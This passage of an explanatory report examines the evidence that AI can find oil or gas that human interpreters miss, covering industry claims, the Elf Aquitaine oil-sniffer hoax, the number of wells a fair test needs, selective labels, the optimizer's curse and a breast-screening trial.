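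Checking what a model relies on can also expose accidental patterns in the prospect data, as Mustafa, Koster and Alregib (2023) found in *Explainable machine learning for hydrocarbon prospect risking*. For instance, a model might learn to favour a data-quality rating only because companies happened to collect better data where they later found gas.

### Indicators find gas more reliably than profits

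Westwood studied 536 prospects drilled between 2008 and September 2019 that companies had publicly said were supported by direct hydrocarbon indicators (DHIs). The wells found oil or gas more often than average, but they were generally no more likely to find commercial fields.

| Area | Found oil or gas: DHI wells | All wells | Commercial: DHI wells | All wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 49% | 34% | 16% | 8% |
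| Maturing and mature | 58% | 55% | 28% | 34% |

Of the five indicators that companies most often reported, only flat spots had a commercial success rate above the 30 per cent average, at 39 per cent. Fit to structure, the consortium's best indicator, was below average. The results may differ because the consortium graded how good the fit was, while Westwood relied on companies' statements that it existed. A company looking for partners also has a reason to describe its indicators generously.

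These results matter for machine scoring because ExxonMobil's algorithm predicts geological success, not commercial success.

The experts have also improved. Westwood's analyst Jackson found that the commercial success rate of DHI wells rose by 11 percentage points after 2014, to 34 per cent, while the rate for all wells rose by 5 points. In 2019 the DHI rate was 8 points above the global average. Westwood credits better seismic data and sounder geological models. This improvement came before ExxonMobil introduced machine scoring, so the experts' scores from earlier decades may be too low a standard for a new AI.

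### Few other machines have faced new exploration wells

Published machine forecasts scored on later exploration wells are hard to find. The closest example is in *Groningen* (Ivlev, 2024), where a model predicts which rock in the Dutch gas field of that name contains gas. It reached an F1 score of 0.79 for gas-bearing rock in 42 blind wells. But Ivlev chose wells spread evenly across an already heavily drilled area, so the model could learn from the wells around them. An interpreter assessing a new prospect usually has much less data.

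The industry is still drilling wells that could provide a harder test. Westwood's *The State of Exploration 2026* (2026) counts 64 "high-impact" wells, which could find a large field or open a new area, in 2025, with a commercial success rate of 31 per cent. Forecasting a 31 per cent chance of success for every well would have scored about 0.21. No AI developer appears to have published comparable forecasts for those wells before they were drilled.

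## Has any AI been shown to find oil that experts missed?

Equinor, ADNOC (Abu Dhabi's national oil company) and Aramco (Saudi Arabia's) made public claims about AI and seismic data in 2025 or 2026. Most of those claims are about speed, and none shows that an AI found oil that experts had missed. Galdor Exploration hopes to find prospects that others overlooked, but the company only started in July 2026.

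Five questions help in checking a claim of this kind:

- What exactly did the AI predict? A trace of oil and a field worth developing are different predictions.
- Did anyone record the prediction before drilling?
- Who chose the wells?
- What did human experts say about the same places?
- How many wells were there, including the dry ones?

An invented example shows how easy it is to get the comparison with experts wrong. An AI marks 40 places in a region, and a company's interpreters mark 30. They agree on 25, and the company drills the ten of those that look safest.

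| Marked by | Places | Wells | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and interpreters | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| AI only | 15 | 0 | unknown |
| Interpreters only | 5 | 0 | unknown |

The company could truthfully announce that its AI had identified all four discoveries, but its interpreters had identified them too. To show that the AI finds oil the interpreters miss, the company would have to drill some of the 15 places that only the AI marked. It should also drill some of the five that only the interpreters marked, since the AI may miss oil that they find.

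Experts can also miss oil because they never had time to look at an area. An AI could find that oil without being better at reading seismic images. Evidence that it reads them better has to come from areas that interpreters studied and rejected.

These questions have better answers for ExxonMobil's scoring algorithm than for most claims, but the algorithm works from people's ratings, so it can't find anything in an image that those people overlooked.

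### What the companies claim

Equinor (2026) reports that AI has increased its capacity to interpret seismic data tenfold, and that it used AI to interpret 2 million square kilometres in 2025. It names no well or discovery that resulted. It also says AI was worth 130 million dollars to the company and its partners that year, but its examples come from outside seismic interpretation. Predicting failures in more than 700 rotating machines has been worth 120 million dollars since 2020, and better planning at the Johan Sverdrup field saved 12 million.

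Equinor says AI found "a solution that no one had considered" at Johan Sverdrup, but the task was to plan wells and field development, not to find oil. The software generates thousands of alternative plans, and the experts concentrate on the best ones. The AI may have outdone experts at this task. However, engineers can estimate what each plan would cost before they choose one, and they can't check a claim about undiscovered oil that way.

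The reported area is also hard to interpret. Two million square kilometres is about the size of the whole Norwegian shelf, so the total may include other countries or count some ground more than once. DK Havenergi, a Danish energy site, gave 700,000 square kilometres in its report of the same announcement. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Riviera, a trade publisher, turned the speed claim into a claim about discoveries when it wrote that interpreting more data with AI was "resulting in new discoveries". Equinor had said only that a good understanding of the geology is key to new discoveries and that the tool is important for this.

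Aramco's claim is also about speed. Its chief executive, Amin Nasser, told a conference in July 2025 that AI had cut the time needed for seismic work from months to weeks to days, S&P Global reported.

ADNOC also claims better accuracy. With AIQ, an Abu Dhabi technology company, it ran a 90-day trial of ENERGYai, which combines a large language model with task-specific AI agents. Zawya's *ADNOC and AIQ successfully complete trial phase of agentic AI solution*, a company announcement from January 2025, reports a 70 per cent improvement in accuracy in major aspects of seismic interpretation. That August, Offshore Engineer's *AIQ, SLB Partner Up to Deploy AI Tool Across ADNOC's Subsurface Ops* reported early results from a test on 15 per cent of ADNOC's data, covering two fields. It said the seismic agent was ten times faster and described the 70 per cent gain as one in "precision" rather than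 accuracy.

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, while precision is the share of an AI's detections that are real. An AI can raise its precision by marking only the most obvious faults, but it then misses more of the others.

A "70 per cent improvement" is also ambiguous unless we know the starting point and how the improvement was calculated. If the old method was right 20 per cent of the time, the new one could be right 34 per cent of the time (1.7 times as often), 76 per cent (70 per cent fewer errors) or 90 per cent (70 percentage points more). "Right" might also mean that the AI agreed with wells or with earlier interpreters. Agreement with interpreters can't show that the AI is better than they are, as with any test against human labels.

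JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, repeated the 70 per cent figure but attributed it to ADNOC, so its report is not independent confirmation. The trial may well have produced a real improvement, but a test on two known fields is weak evidence of how well the system would find new ones.

Claims about features that people can't see are harder to judge. GEO ExPro's *Shaking up the Earth*, a promotional article about the interpretation software Geoteric, says that AI reveals features "so subtle they are invisible to the human eye". This is possible, because seismic data are numbers and software can pick up differences too small to show as a change of colour on a screen. But noise also contains patterns that people can't see, and the article includes no drilling results to show whether the software is finding real features or noise.

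The same article describes AI as a "co-pilot" whose results interpreters are expected to accept or improve. They can do that with a fault they can see, but they have no good basis for accepting or deleting a feature that really is invisible to them. An interpreter who deletes everything doubtful would remove the features that were supposed to make the software better than people.

Galdor comes closest to looking specifically for oil that experts missed. In October 2026, when it was less than three months old, it agreed to use seismic data and an AI model from TGS, an energy data company, to look for prospects in and around the North Sea. According to Offshore Engineer's *TGS, Galdor Partner on AI-Driven North Sea Exploration* (2026), Galdor wants to find opportunities that conventional methods may have "overlooked or underestimated". At Slagugle, the first drilling result came about four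 years after the licensing round, so Galdor may have few results before 2030.

Showing that experts "overlooked" a prospect would take different evidence from showing that they "underestimated" one. Companies tend to underestimate their chance of making a discovery, so Galdor could find underestimated prospects just by being less pessimistic. An overlooked prospect would be stronger evidence for the AI, provided interpreters had studied the same data and seen nothing there.

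### Faster interpretation is useful anyway

An AI can be worth buying for its speed even if its interpretations are no better than an expert's. It is quite plausible that software traces layers and faults ten times faster than a person, and companies can measure its speed without drilling.

The whole job may speed up much less than the tracing does. Suppose an interpreter spends 100 hours on a project, 60 tracing faults and layers and 40 working out what they mean. If AI does the tracing in six hours, the project still takes 46 hours, which is only about twice as fast. If the interpreter then spends 20 hours correcting the AI's tracing, the project takes 66 hours.

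Even saving time could improve the interpretation, because an interpreter with a spare day could test a second explanation. A company could also study areas it had never had time for, and any oil it found there would be worth as much as oil found through better detection.

An AI that consistently misidentifies a certain kind of fault could quickly repeat the error across every survey the company owns, while a person who makes the same mistake affects a few projects.

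### The oil sniffer at Elf Aquitaine

The oil industry has had an extreme case of a detector that outsiders couldn't inspect. In May 1976 Elf Aquitaine, the French state oil company, signed a secret contract for exclusive use of a machine that supposedly detected oil from an aeroplane. AAPG's *The Great Oil Sniffer Hoax* describes the inventors as Alain de Villegas, a Belgian aristocrat and engineer, and Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian television repairman.

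One device, Delta, was for surveys from high altitude and made a sound when it supposedly detected oil. The other, Omega, was for closer work on the ground and showed black-and-white images on a small screen. Le Monde (1984) reported that observers could see only a console in a van, while the essential part stayed hidden under a tent. Bonassoli said he had discovered a new particle and could give it information that let it recognise oil or other minerals.

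Elf first tried the machine over fields it already knew. The machine printed maps that closely resembled Elf's own, which convinced the observers, including the company's president, Pierre Guillaumat. But the inventors had Elf's information about those fields. AAPG blames a mole inside the company, but France's Court of Auditors, whose conclusions Le Monde printed, found that Elf's managers had deliberately supplied data on known fields and old wells.

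Elf then began a well at Montégut in south-western France in January 1977. It reached 4,483 metres and found nothing. The inventors said the well was in the wrong place and had missed the reservoir. In Zululand, South Africa, Elf drilled against the advice of its geologists, who doubted that the area held oil. The well took nearly 600 days and 100 million francs, and went through more than 2,000 metres of basalt. By AAPG's account, the pipe stuck about 1,500 metres below the depth where the inventors had predicted oil. They said Elf should have drilled another 200 metres, which put the oil about 1,700 metres deeper than they had first predicted.

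Elf signed a second contract in June 1978. The South African well was probably still under way, given how long it took, but Elf already had the disappointing result from Montégut.

Jules Horowitz, a senior physicist at France's atomic energy commission, brought the affair to an end. The industry ministry had sent him to Elf as an expert in February 1979. Bonassoli usually showed newcomers how Omega worked by putting a drawing behind a wall, and Omega displayed it on the screen. On 24 May, Horowitz asked him to repeat the demonstration with a ruler. Horowitz placed the ruler behind the wall himself and bent it without telling Bonassoli, but the screen showed a straight ruler.

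When investigators took the machine apart, they found photocopies, made in advance, of the images from that day's demonstration. They also found a video recorder with a prerecorded tape that the operator could start at will.

Le Monde puts the cost at about 800 million francs, close to Elf's profit for 1976. TIME's *France* (1984) says more than 150 million dollars, which roughly matches at the exchange rates of the time. AAPG gives a range of 50 to 250 million dollars and says nobody has established the total.

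In 1984, Elf's managers still thought the bet had been justified, because a working detector would have been worth so much and the company was by then spending 6 to 8 billion francs a year on exploration. Le Monde pointed out that exploration spending had barely exceeded 2 billion in 1976–1978. Its science writer accepted that a large company should gamble on unlikely inventions, but compared the affair to poker, where a player pays a stake to see the cards. Elf had paid most of the money before it learned that the detector didn't work, although the ruler test would have cost almost nothing in 1976.

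Drilling may have continued even after the ruler test. AAPG dates another well to July 1980, at Cabo de Gata in south-eastern Spain, on a site chosen using data from a sniffer plane flight. The well went through 1,128 metres of volcanic rock and found no sign of oil. The permits dated from March 1979 and required a well within two years, which might explain why Elf went ahead.

### How the claim survived for three years

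There is no reason to think today's AI companies are faking their results. But several of the things that kept the sniffer from being exposed could also keep people from noticing that an AI built in good faith doesn't work very well.

Elf tested the machine on fields for which the inventors already had the answers. An AI developer can accidentally do the same by testing a network on a field whose wells or maps were in its training data.

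The inventors could also explain away each dry hole, and such explanations are sometimes true, as the near miss at Johan Sverdrup shows. So a developer should state before drilling where the oil is, how deep it lies and which result would count as a failure, because otherwise no single well can prove the AI wrong.

Elf's experts were not free to object. The company had told its geologists to cooperate with the inventors, and the physicists and computer scientists who joined them in June 1978 were meant to learn how the machine worked rather than question whether it did. The Court of Auditors concluded that managers had favoured large surveys over small tests of the instruments. Elf took some permits and gave up others based on the machine's readings, so its drilling results also had the problem of selective labels.

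Some people still believed in the invention after the test. Paul Alba, who ran much of the operation for Elf, told the auditors that there might still have been "something" in it. He argued that Elf had examined only the latest machines and never the first generation, which had given some good results in 1976 and 1977 that nobody had explained. AI developers could make a similar defence. Because they replace their models often, they could say that the version that failed is out of date and that nobody has tested the new one yet.

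Secrecy made this worse by keeping out the scientists who could have judged the machine. The inventors threatened to sell it to the Americans when Elf asked too many questions. They also said it could detect submarines, and it then became a military secret.

Oil companies have good reasons for secrecy. If one announces a promising prospect before it holds the licence, a competitor can bid for it, and a company that has paid for a better model won't want to give it away. But Horowitz could test Omega without knowing how it worked, as long as he knew the right answer and Bonassoli did not. A company can keep its model secret and still let an outsider test it on wells whose results the company hasn't seen. It could also lodge its forecasts with a regulator before drilling and publish them once the licences are settled.

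The Court of Auditors considered Elf's drilling an expensive way to seek proof that the machine worked, and thought drilling could not provide that proof. In a footnote, it wondered what would have happened if one of the wells had found oil, either by luck or because the inventors had used ordinary geophysical data to pick a good site. In a better area, where 30 per cent of wells succeed, three wells sited by a machine that detects nothing would have a 66 per cent chance of producing at least one discovery. Elf renewed the contract after a dry hole, so a discovery would probably have kept the project going for years.

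## What would prove that an AI beats the experts?

The strongest proof would come from wells where the AI and the experts both recorded forecasts before drilling, including wells on some prospects the experts had rejected. A count of discoveries is much weaker evidence. Even if an AI is better than the experts, it can take hundreds of wells to show it.

### Counting discoveries

In the simplest test, a company lets its interpreters choose half its wells and an AI choose the other half, then compares the success rates. Suppose the interpreters' wells succeed 35 per cent of the time in the long run and the AI's 45 per cent. If each side drills ten wells, there is still a 41 per cent chance that the interpreters will make at least as many discoveries as the AI.

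To plan a larger test, the company has to decide how much risk of a wrong conclusion it will accept. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference they are looking for, which they call 80 per cent power. If a and b are the two success rates and m is their average, the number of wells each side needs is

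n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)².

The 1.96 sets the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 sets the power.

Westwood Energy's *Norway State of Exploration 2016-2025* counts 279 exploration well programmes at an estimated total cost of 10 billion dollars, or about 36 million each. We can estimate the time needed from the 40 wildcats that companies completed off Norway in 2025.

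| AI's success rate | Interpreters' success rate | Wells per side | Cost of all wells | Time at Norway's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 376 | $27 billion | 19 years |
| 60% | 35% | 62 | $4.4 billion | 3 years |

Seismic surveys would add to the cost, but companies would drill many of the wells anyway, so most of this money is not an extra cost of the test. The time required is a bigger obstacle. Nobody would still be using the same AI model after 19 years, and no single company drills 40 wildcats a year off Norway. The AI and the interpreters would also need equally good areas to choose from, since an AI that picked wells beside known fields would beat interpreters who worked in unexplored areas.

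### Three discoveries in a row

An AI developer whose first three wells all find oil will impress investors, but it could just be lucky. If 35 per cent of wells succeed, the chance that three random wells all succeed is 0.35³, or about 4 per cent. But if 20 firms each drill three wells using AI that adds nothing, the chance that at least one firm finds oil in all three is 1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁰, or 58 per cent. That firm will probably advertise its record, while the other 19 don't publicise theirs.

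Luck can also explain much of the difference between established oil companies. Milkov and Navidi (2019), in *Randomness, Serendipity and Luck in Petroleum Exploration*, studied the eight largest explorers off Norway, which drilled 497 of the area's 636 exploration wells between 1966 and 2005. For each company they measured how far its success rate, s, was from the group's overall rate, r, allowing for the number of wells it had drilled, n:

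z² = (s − r)² / [r(1 − r)/n].

They then simulated 10,000 sets of results in which every difference between companies came from chance. The real companies' success rates varied no more than chance could explain, either between companies in the same five-year period or within one company over time.

This doesn't mean that the companies had no skill. Milkov and Navidi estimate that wells at random places off Norway would succeed only 1.3 per cent of the time, while the industry's rate rose from about 20 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent over 50 years. The eight companies may have been about equally skilled, or they may have drilled too few wells, an average of 62 each, for a difference to show. With that many wells, two companies could be reliably told apart only if their success rates were as different as 60 and 35 per cent.

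A larger dataset, covering 733 companies and 3,258 wells worldwide from 2008 to 2017, did show differences beyond luck. For discoveries, the companies' z² values added up to 191, while chance alone would give about 74, so Milkov and Navidi attribute 74/191, or 39 per cent, of the variation to luck. For commercial discoveries, luck's share was 25 per cent.

Milkov and Navidi attribute the rest to skill in their summary of the study, *The Role of Serendipity, Randomness and Luck in Petroleum Exploration* (2019). That probably overstates skill, because a company with licences in easy areas will succeed more often even if its interpreters are average. When they compared wells in areas at a similar stage of exploration, luck accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in discoveries in mature areas and 100 per cent in frontier areas, where companies have drilled few wells.

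A short run of frontier wells can be misleading. BP took part in 14 and Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company, in 19, and neither made a commercial discovery. Two much smaller companies, Avner and Pearl, each took part in one well and made a commercial discovery. At the 8 per cent commercial success rate that Westwood found for frontier wells, a company with 14 average prospects has a 31 per cent chance of making no commercial discovery. A new AI company could easily have a record like Avner's.

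A discovery can also happen for the wrong reason. The first well at Draugen, a field off Norway, was meant to test one sandstone but found oil in another that nobody had known was a reservoir. Milkov and Navidi quote Albino Quadrelli of the Italian company AGIP, who judged that 74 per cent of about 200 successful wells from 2004 to 2006 succeeded by chance, because their forecasts were wrong or far from the results. An AI should therefore get full credit only if it predicted the right layer.

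### Letting both sides forecast the same wells

In a better test, the AI and the experts each estimate the chance of success at the same prospects. Each well result then helps evaluate both, and neither can win by getting easier prospects.

Suppose the expert's forecast is p, the AI's is q, and q is the true probability. The AI's gain at each well is the expert's squared error minus its own. For example, if the expert says 0.3 and the AI says 0.5:

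| Result | Expert's squared error | AI's squared error | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Dry hole | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

Each result happens half the time, so the AI gains 0.04 on average. In general, the average gain is (p − q)². But it varies a great deal from well to well, with a variance of 4(p − q)²q(1 − q). For a 5 per cent risk of a false result and 80 per cent power, the number of wells needed is (1.96 + 0.84)² times the variance, divided by the square of the average gain. This simplifies to about

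n = 31.4 × q(1 − q) / (p − q)².

If the AI's forecast is 0.5 at every well:

| Expert's forecast | Gap | Wells needed | Cost at $36 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 196 | $7.0 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 87 | $3.1 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 49 | $1.8 billion |

Only wells where the AI and the expert made different forecasts can help show which is better, because identical forecasts get the same score whatever the result. Suppose their forecasts differ by 0.3 at one prospect in five and match at the rest. A company that ignores these differences when choosing where to drill will need about 435 wells to get 87 useful ones. It will need far fewer if it deliberately drills where the forecasts differ.

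These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the AI is exactly right. Suppose the AI estimates the chance at 0.5 and the expert estimates it at 0.3, but the true chance is 0.45. The AI is still much closer, but its average gain halves to 0.02 and the number of wells needed rises from 196 to about 777.

The formula also assumes that wells are independent, but often they are not. Prospects in one area may depend on the same source rock, so they tend to succeed or fail together, as Noble Energy's eight successful wells after Tamar did. If wells came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group, the company would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many wells, or about 157 instead of 87.

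As with the Mexican wells, the company should first correct the experts' forecasts for past pessimism. It can also include prospects where the AI is more doubtful than the experts. If the AI beats the experts both on these and on prospects where it is more optimistic, a general correction for pessimism can't explain its advantage.

Milkov's *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* reports a test of this kind in which 104 explorers answered questions about the same eleven wells before drilling. They gave very different chances of success for the same well, and their average forecasts did little to separate future discoveries from dry holes. When they had to pick an outcome rather than give a probability, they did only slightly better than random guessing.

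People who had worked on a prospect or seen a company's private data about it made worse forecasts on average than those who saw only the public information in the survey. The insiders may have become attached to their prospects, but Milkov warns that the results are preliminary. The survey's 7,068 answers concerned only eleven wells. By the formula above, a forecaster who correctly gives every well a probability of 0.5 would need about 31 wells to reliably beat even an opponent who always says 0 or 1.

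### The prospects nobody drilled

Testing the AI and the experts on the same wells does not help if the experts choose all the wells. Suppose a company has 100 prospects and its experts choose 30 to drill. An AI, working separately, flags 40 of the 100 as likely to succeed.

| | Drilled | Discoveries | Not drilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 3 | 50 |

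Across the 30 wells, three-quarters of the prospects the AI flagged succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those it did not flag. If the company had drilled only the flagged prospects, it would have avoided seven dry holes but missed three discoveries. This is useful evidence that the AI can pick out weak prospects among those the experts like.

But the claim that the AI finds prospects that experts miss depends on the 20 flagged prospects that nobody drilled. The AI's precision is the share of its 40 flagged prospects that hold oil or gas. That share is 37.5 per cent (15 of 40) if all 20 undrilled prospects are dry, and 87.5 per cent (35 of 40) if they all hold oil or gas. The drilling record doesn't show where in that range the precision falls.

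This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail. Researchers can see whether a defendant the judge released returned to court, but not whether one the judge jailed would have. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias. It arises when only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease get the confirming test.

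D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made. An AI for choosing wells has the same gap in its record when it recommends a well that the experts rejected, which is where it could add the most.

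Selective labels also affect what an AI learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on the cases people selected learns how likely an outcome is given that a person already thought it likely. An AI trained on drilled prospects may therefore rank the prospects experts like quite accurately but still be unreliable about the ones they reject.

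### Drilling some of the rejects

The surest remedy is to drill some prospects that the AI flagged and the experts rejected. In the example, suppose the company drills five of those 20 and two succeed. Then between 17 and 32 of the 40 flagged prospects hold oil or gas, so the AI's precision is between 42.5 and 80 per cent. Each extra well narrows that range by 2.5 percentage points and costs about 36 million dollars. Drilling all 20 would cost about 720 million dollars.

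The company should choose the five at random from the 20. It could then use them to estimate how many of the other 15 would succeed, though five wells would give only a rough estimate. If managers pick the five that look best to them, the company will learn little about the rest.

If the experts were right to reject these prospects, most of the money will be lost. The company that drills would also bear the whole cost while many others learn from the result, a problem the Norwegian Offshore Directorate describes in exploration generally. The directorate suggests that better data sharing and public funding for wells drilled to learn about the rock can reduce this problem. Governments could also pay for some wells that test the AI, although the directorate does not propose this.

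### Making more of the wells there are

Reweighting is a cheaper remedy. The company gives more weight to drilled prospects that resemble the undrilled ones. Suppose half of the AI's 40 flagged prospects have strong direct hydrocarbon indicators and half have weak ones, and the experts mostly drilled the strong ones.

| Flagged prospects | Total | Drilled | Discoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
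| Strong indicators | 20 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weak indicators | 20 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If each success rate holds for its whole group, about 26 of the 40 prospects would succeed, so the AI's precision would be 66 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the drilled prospects alone. But the estimate for 20 of the prospects is based on just four wells. If only one of those wells had been a discovery instead of two, the AI's estimated precision would have been 53 per cent.

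According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an exact answer requires assuming that, among prospects with the same recorded features, whether a prospect was drilled is unrelated to whether it holds oil, and that every kind of prospect has some chance of being drilled. Neither assumption is safe here. The experts may have drilled those four weak prospects because of something missing from the database, such as a trace of oil in a nearby well, and the other 16 may be much worse. ExxonMobil's few successes on weakly rated prospects show how little data there can be on them.

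*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) studies what researchers can conclude when past decision makers knew things that are missing from the data. A company that isn't willing to assume much can report a range instead of a single number, then narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time.

If we assume, for example, that undrilled flagged prospects succeed no more often than drilled ones, the upper end of the range drops from 87.5 to 75 per cent. But this assumes that the experts picked the better prospects to drill, and anyone who claims the AI finds good prospects that experts miss would dispute that.

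### What a randomised trial could add

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial can avoid part of the problem without requiring anyone to follow the AI's advice. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which the human decision maker sees the AI's recommendation, then compare the results with those from the other cases.

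Suppose a company randomly splits 200 prospects into two groups of 100. Its interpreters choose 30 prospects to drill from each group, but they see the AI's advice for only one group. Let T be the number of prospects in a group that hold producible oil or gas. T is unknown, but it should be about the same for both groups because the split is random.

| | With AI advice | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | 18 | 14 |
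| Dry holes | 12 | 16 |
| Good prospects missed | T − 18 | T − 14 |
| Total errors | T − 6 | T + 2 |

Nobody knows T, but it cancels out when we subtract one total from the other, so we can tell that the interpreters made eight fewer errors with the AI's advice. Sixty wells are far too few to rule out luck, and a real trial would need hundreds of wells unless the AI's advice made a very large difference. The company would also have to keep the results of one group from influencing decisions about the other, which is difficult when neighbouring prospects share geology.

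Ben-Michael and colleagues used their method on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen bail hearings, a judge received a recommendation from a scoring formula based on the person's age and criminal history. Across the 1,891 cases they analysed, the judge agreed with the formula about 6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation, but was wrong about as often as without it.

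The formula alone tended to make worse decisions than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions, although today's models are much stronger than those of 2024.

Such a trial can give only a range for an AI working alone. D'Amour shows that with one group of human decisions for comparison, the width of the range depends on how many cases the AI would accept but the humans rejected. In the drilling example, those are again the 20 flagged prospects that nobody drilled. Combining both groups of a trial can narrow the range, because people with the AI's advice will choose somewhat different wells from people without it.

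### Why the best-looking prospects disappoint

Even unbiased forecasts will look too optimistic if a company drills only the prospects with the highest forecasts. Suppose three prospects each hold 60 million barrels, and the estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 million. The largest of the three estimates will average 77 million, because it is the one with the most favourable error. If the company drills that prospect, it will find, on average, 17 million fewer barrels than estimated.

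Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect is smaller if one option really is better, because the company then more often picks it on its merits. The original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, which a reader spotted. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures. For three options with errors of 20 million barrels, they are as follows.

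| Difference in true size between one prospect and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 million barrels | 33% |
| 20 million barrels | 11 million | 73% |
| 40 million barrels | 4 million | 92% |
| 60 million barrels | 1 million | 98% |

The more prospects a company evaluates, the more its largest estimate tends to overstate the truth. If every prospect actually holds 60 million barrels, the largest of ten estimates will average about 91 million, and the largest of 100 about 110 million. An AI that lets a company screen ten times as many prospects will therefore produce larger estimates at the top of the list, even if it reads seismic images no better than a person does.

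A related problem affects auctions for drilling rights. The company that most overestimates an area's value tends to bid the most and win, so it often pays too much. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, Capen, Clapp and Campbell coined the term "winner's curse" for this in a 1971 paper. The optimizer's curse can occur even without rival bidders, when someone chooses among uncertain estimates.

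It also offers a less personal explanation for some of the volume overestimates in companies' look-backs. AAPG Explorer's *Myth of the Prospector Lingers* attributes them mainly to explorers who come to believe in their own prospects. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, a company would need to compare its estimates for all its prospects, including those it never drilled, with what those prospects really hold. Selective labels are again the obstacle, because the company finds out what a prospect holds only by drilling it.

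The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for similar prospects. If true sizes vary as much as the errors do, the company should move the estimate halfway. With an average of 60 million barrels, an estimate of 100 million would become 80 million. If the errors vary more than the true sizes do, the company should move the estimate more than halfway.

The curse also affects the choice of wells for testing an AI. A company can save money by drilling where the AI and the experts disagree most, because it then needs the fewest wells to tell whose forecasts are better. But the gap may be large partly because the AI has made an unusually large error there. If both the AI and the experts make errors, the true chance will usually lie between their forecasts, and the company will need more wells than the formula gives. It should still drill where they disagree, but it should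 not assume the AI is always right when deciding how many wells to drill.

### How a breast-screening trial found the missed cases

Medicine has a great advantage over oil exploration because a missed cancer often shows up later. The MASAI trial in Sweden used this to test AI in breast screening, as Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

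The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. This gave them information about the women whose scans had looked healthy, a group comparable to prospects that nobody drilled.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
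| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. It also reports that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, and that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

The trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it may have been better. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept any increase below 20 per cent, so the AI met their standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced the rate by 12 per cent, which the evidence does not establish. The trial included over 100,000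 women, but only 175 interval cancers occurred.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists catch more cancers is stronger, but it also needs careful interpretation. Judging by the percentages, screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. An AI can therefore raise the share of cancers that screening catches partly by finding cancers that nobody would otherwise have noticed during the trial.

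MASAI also tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that the AI alone reads scans better than they do.

Unlike a missed cancer, missed oil causes no symptoms, so it can stay unnoticed for decades, as the oil at Johan Sverdrup did after the near miss in 1976. The closest equivalent to MASAI's follow-up would be to track the prospects that companies reject. In Norway, when a company returns an area in a well-explored part of the shelf, the government can offer it to other companies, which may have different ideas about it. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate also thinks AI could help companies reassess prospects they had downgraded. An AI developer could record forecasts for all the prospects in returned areas and wait for other companies to drill some of them.

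Such a record would still be selective, because the new owners would drill only the prospects they liked. It would also have to separate the effect of better interpretation from that of better data. In 2025, companies discovered gas and condensate, a light oil, at Lofn and Langemann, in one of the most explored parts of the North Sea. They had new seabed seismic recordings and had updated their interpretation of the geology. If an AI had picked out Lofn from those recordings, it would have needed to beat interpreters who also had them to prove it was better than the experts.

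## What can be checked before a well is drilled?

A company can test an AI on wells it has already drilled, on synthetic images and on its own earlier forecasts. These tests cost far less than a new exploration well and are good at exposing an AI that doesn't work, but they can't show that an undrilled prospect holds oil.

### Blind wells and how the answer leaks

Many published tests on blind wells, whose results are withheld from the AI, check its predictions about the rock rather than the oil. The AI estimates acoustic impedance, a property of the rock, from the seismic image, and researchers compare the estimate with measurements from inside the well.

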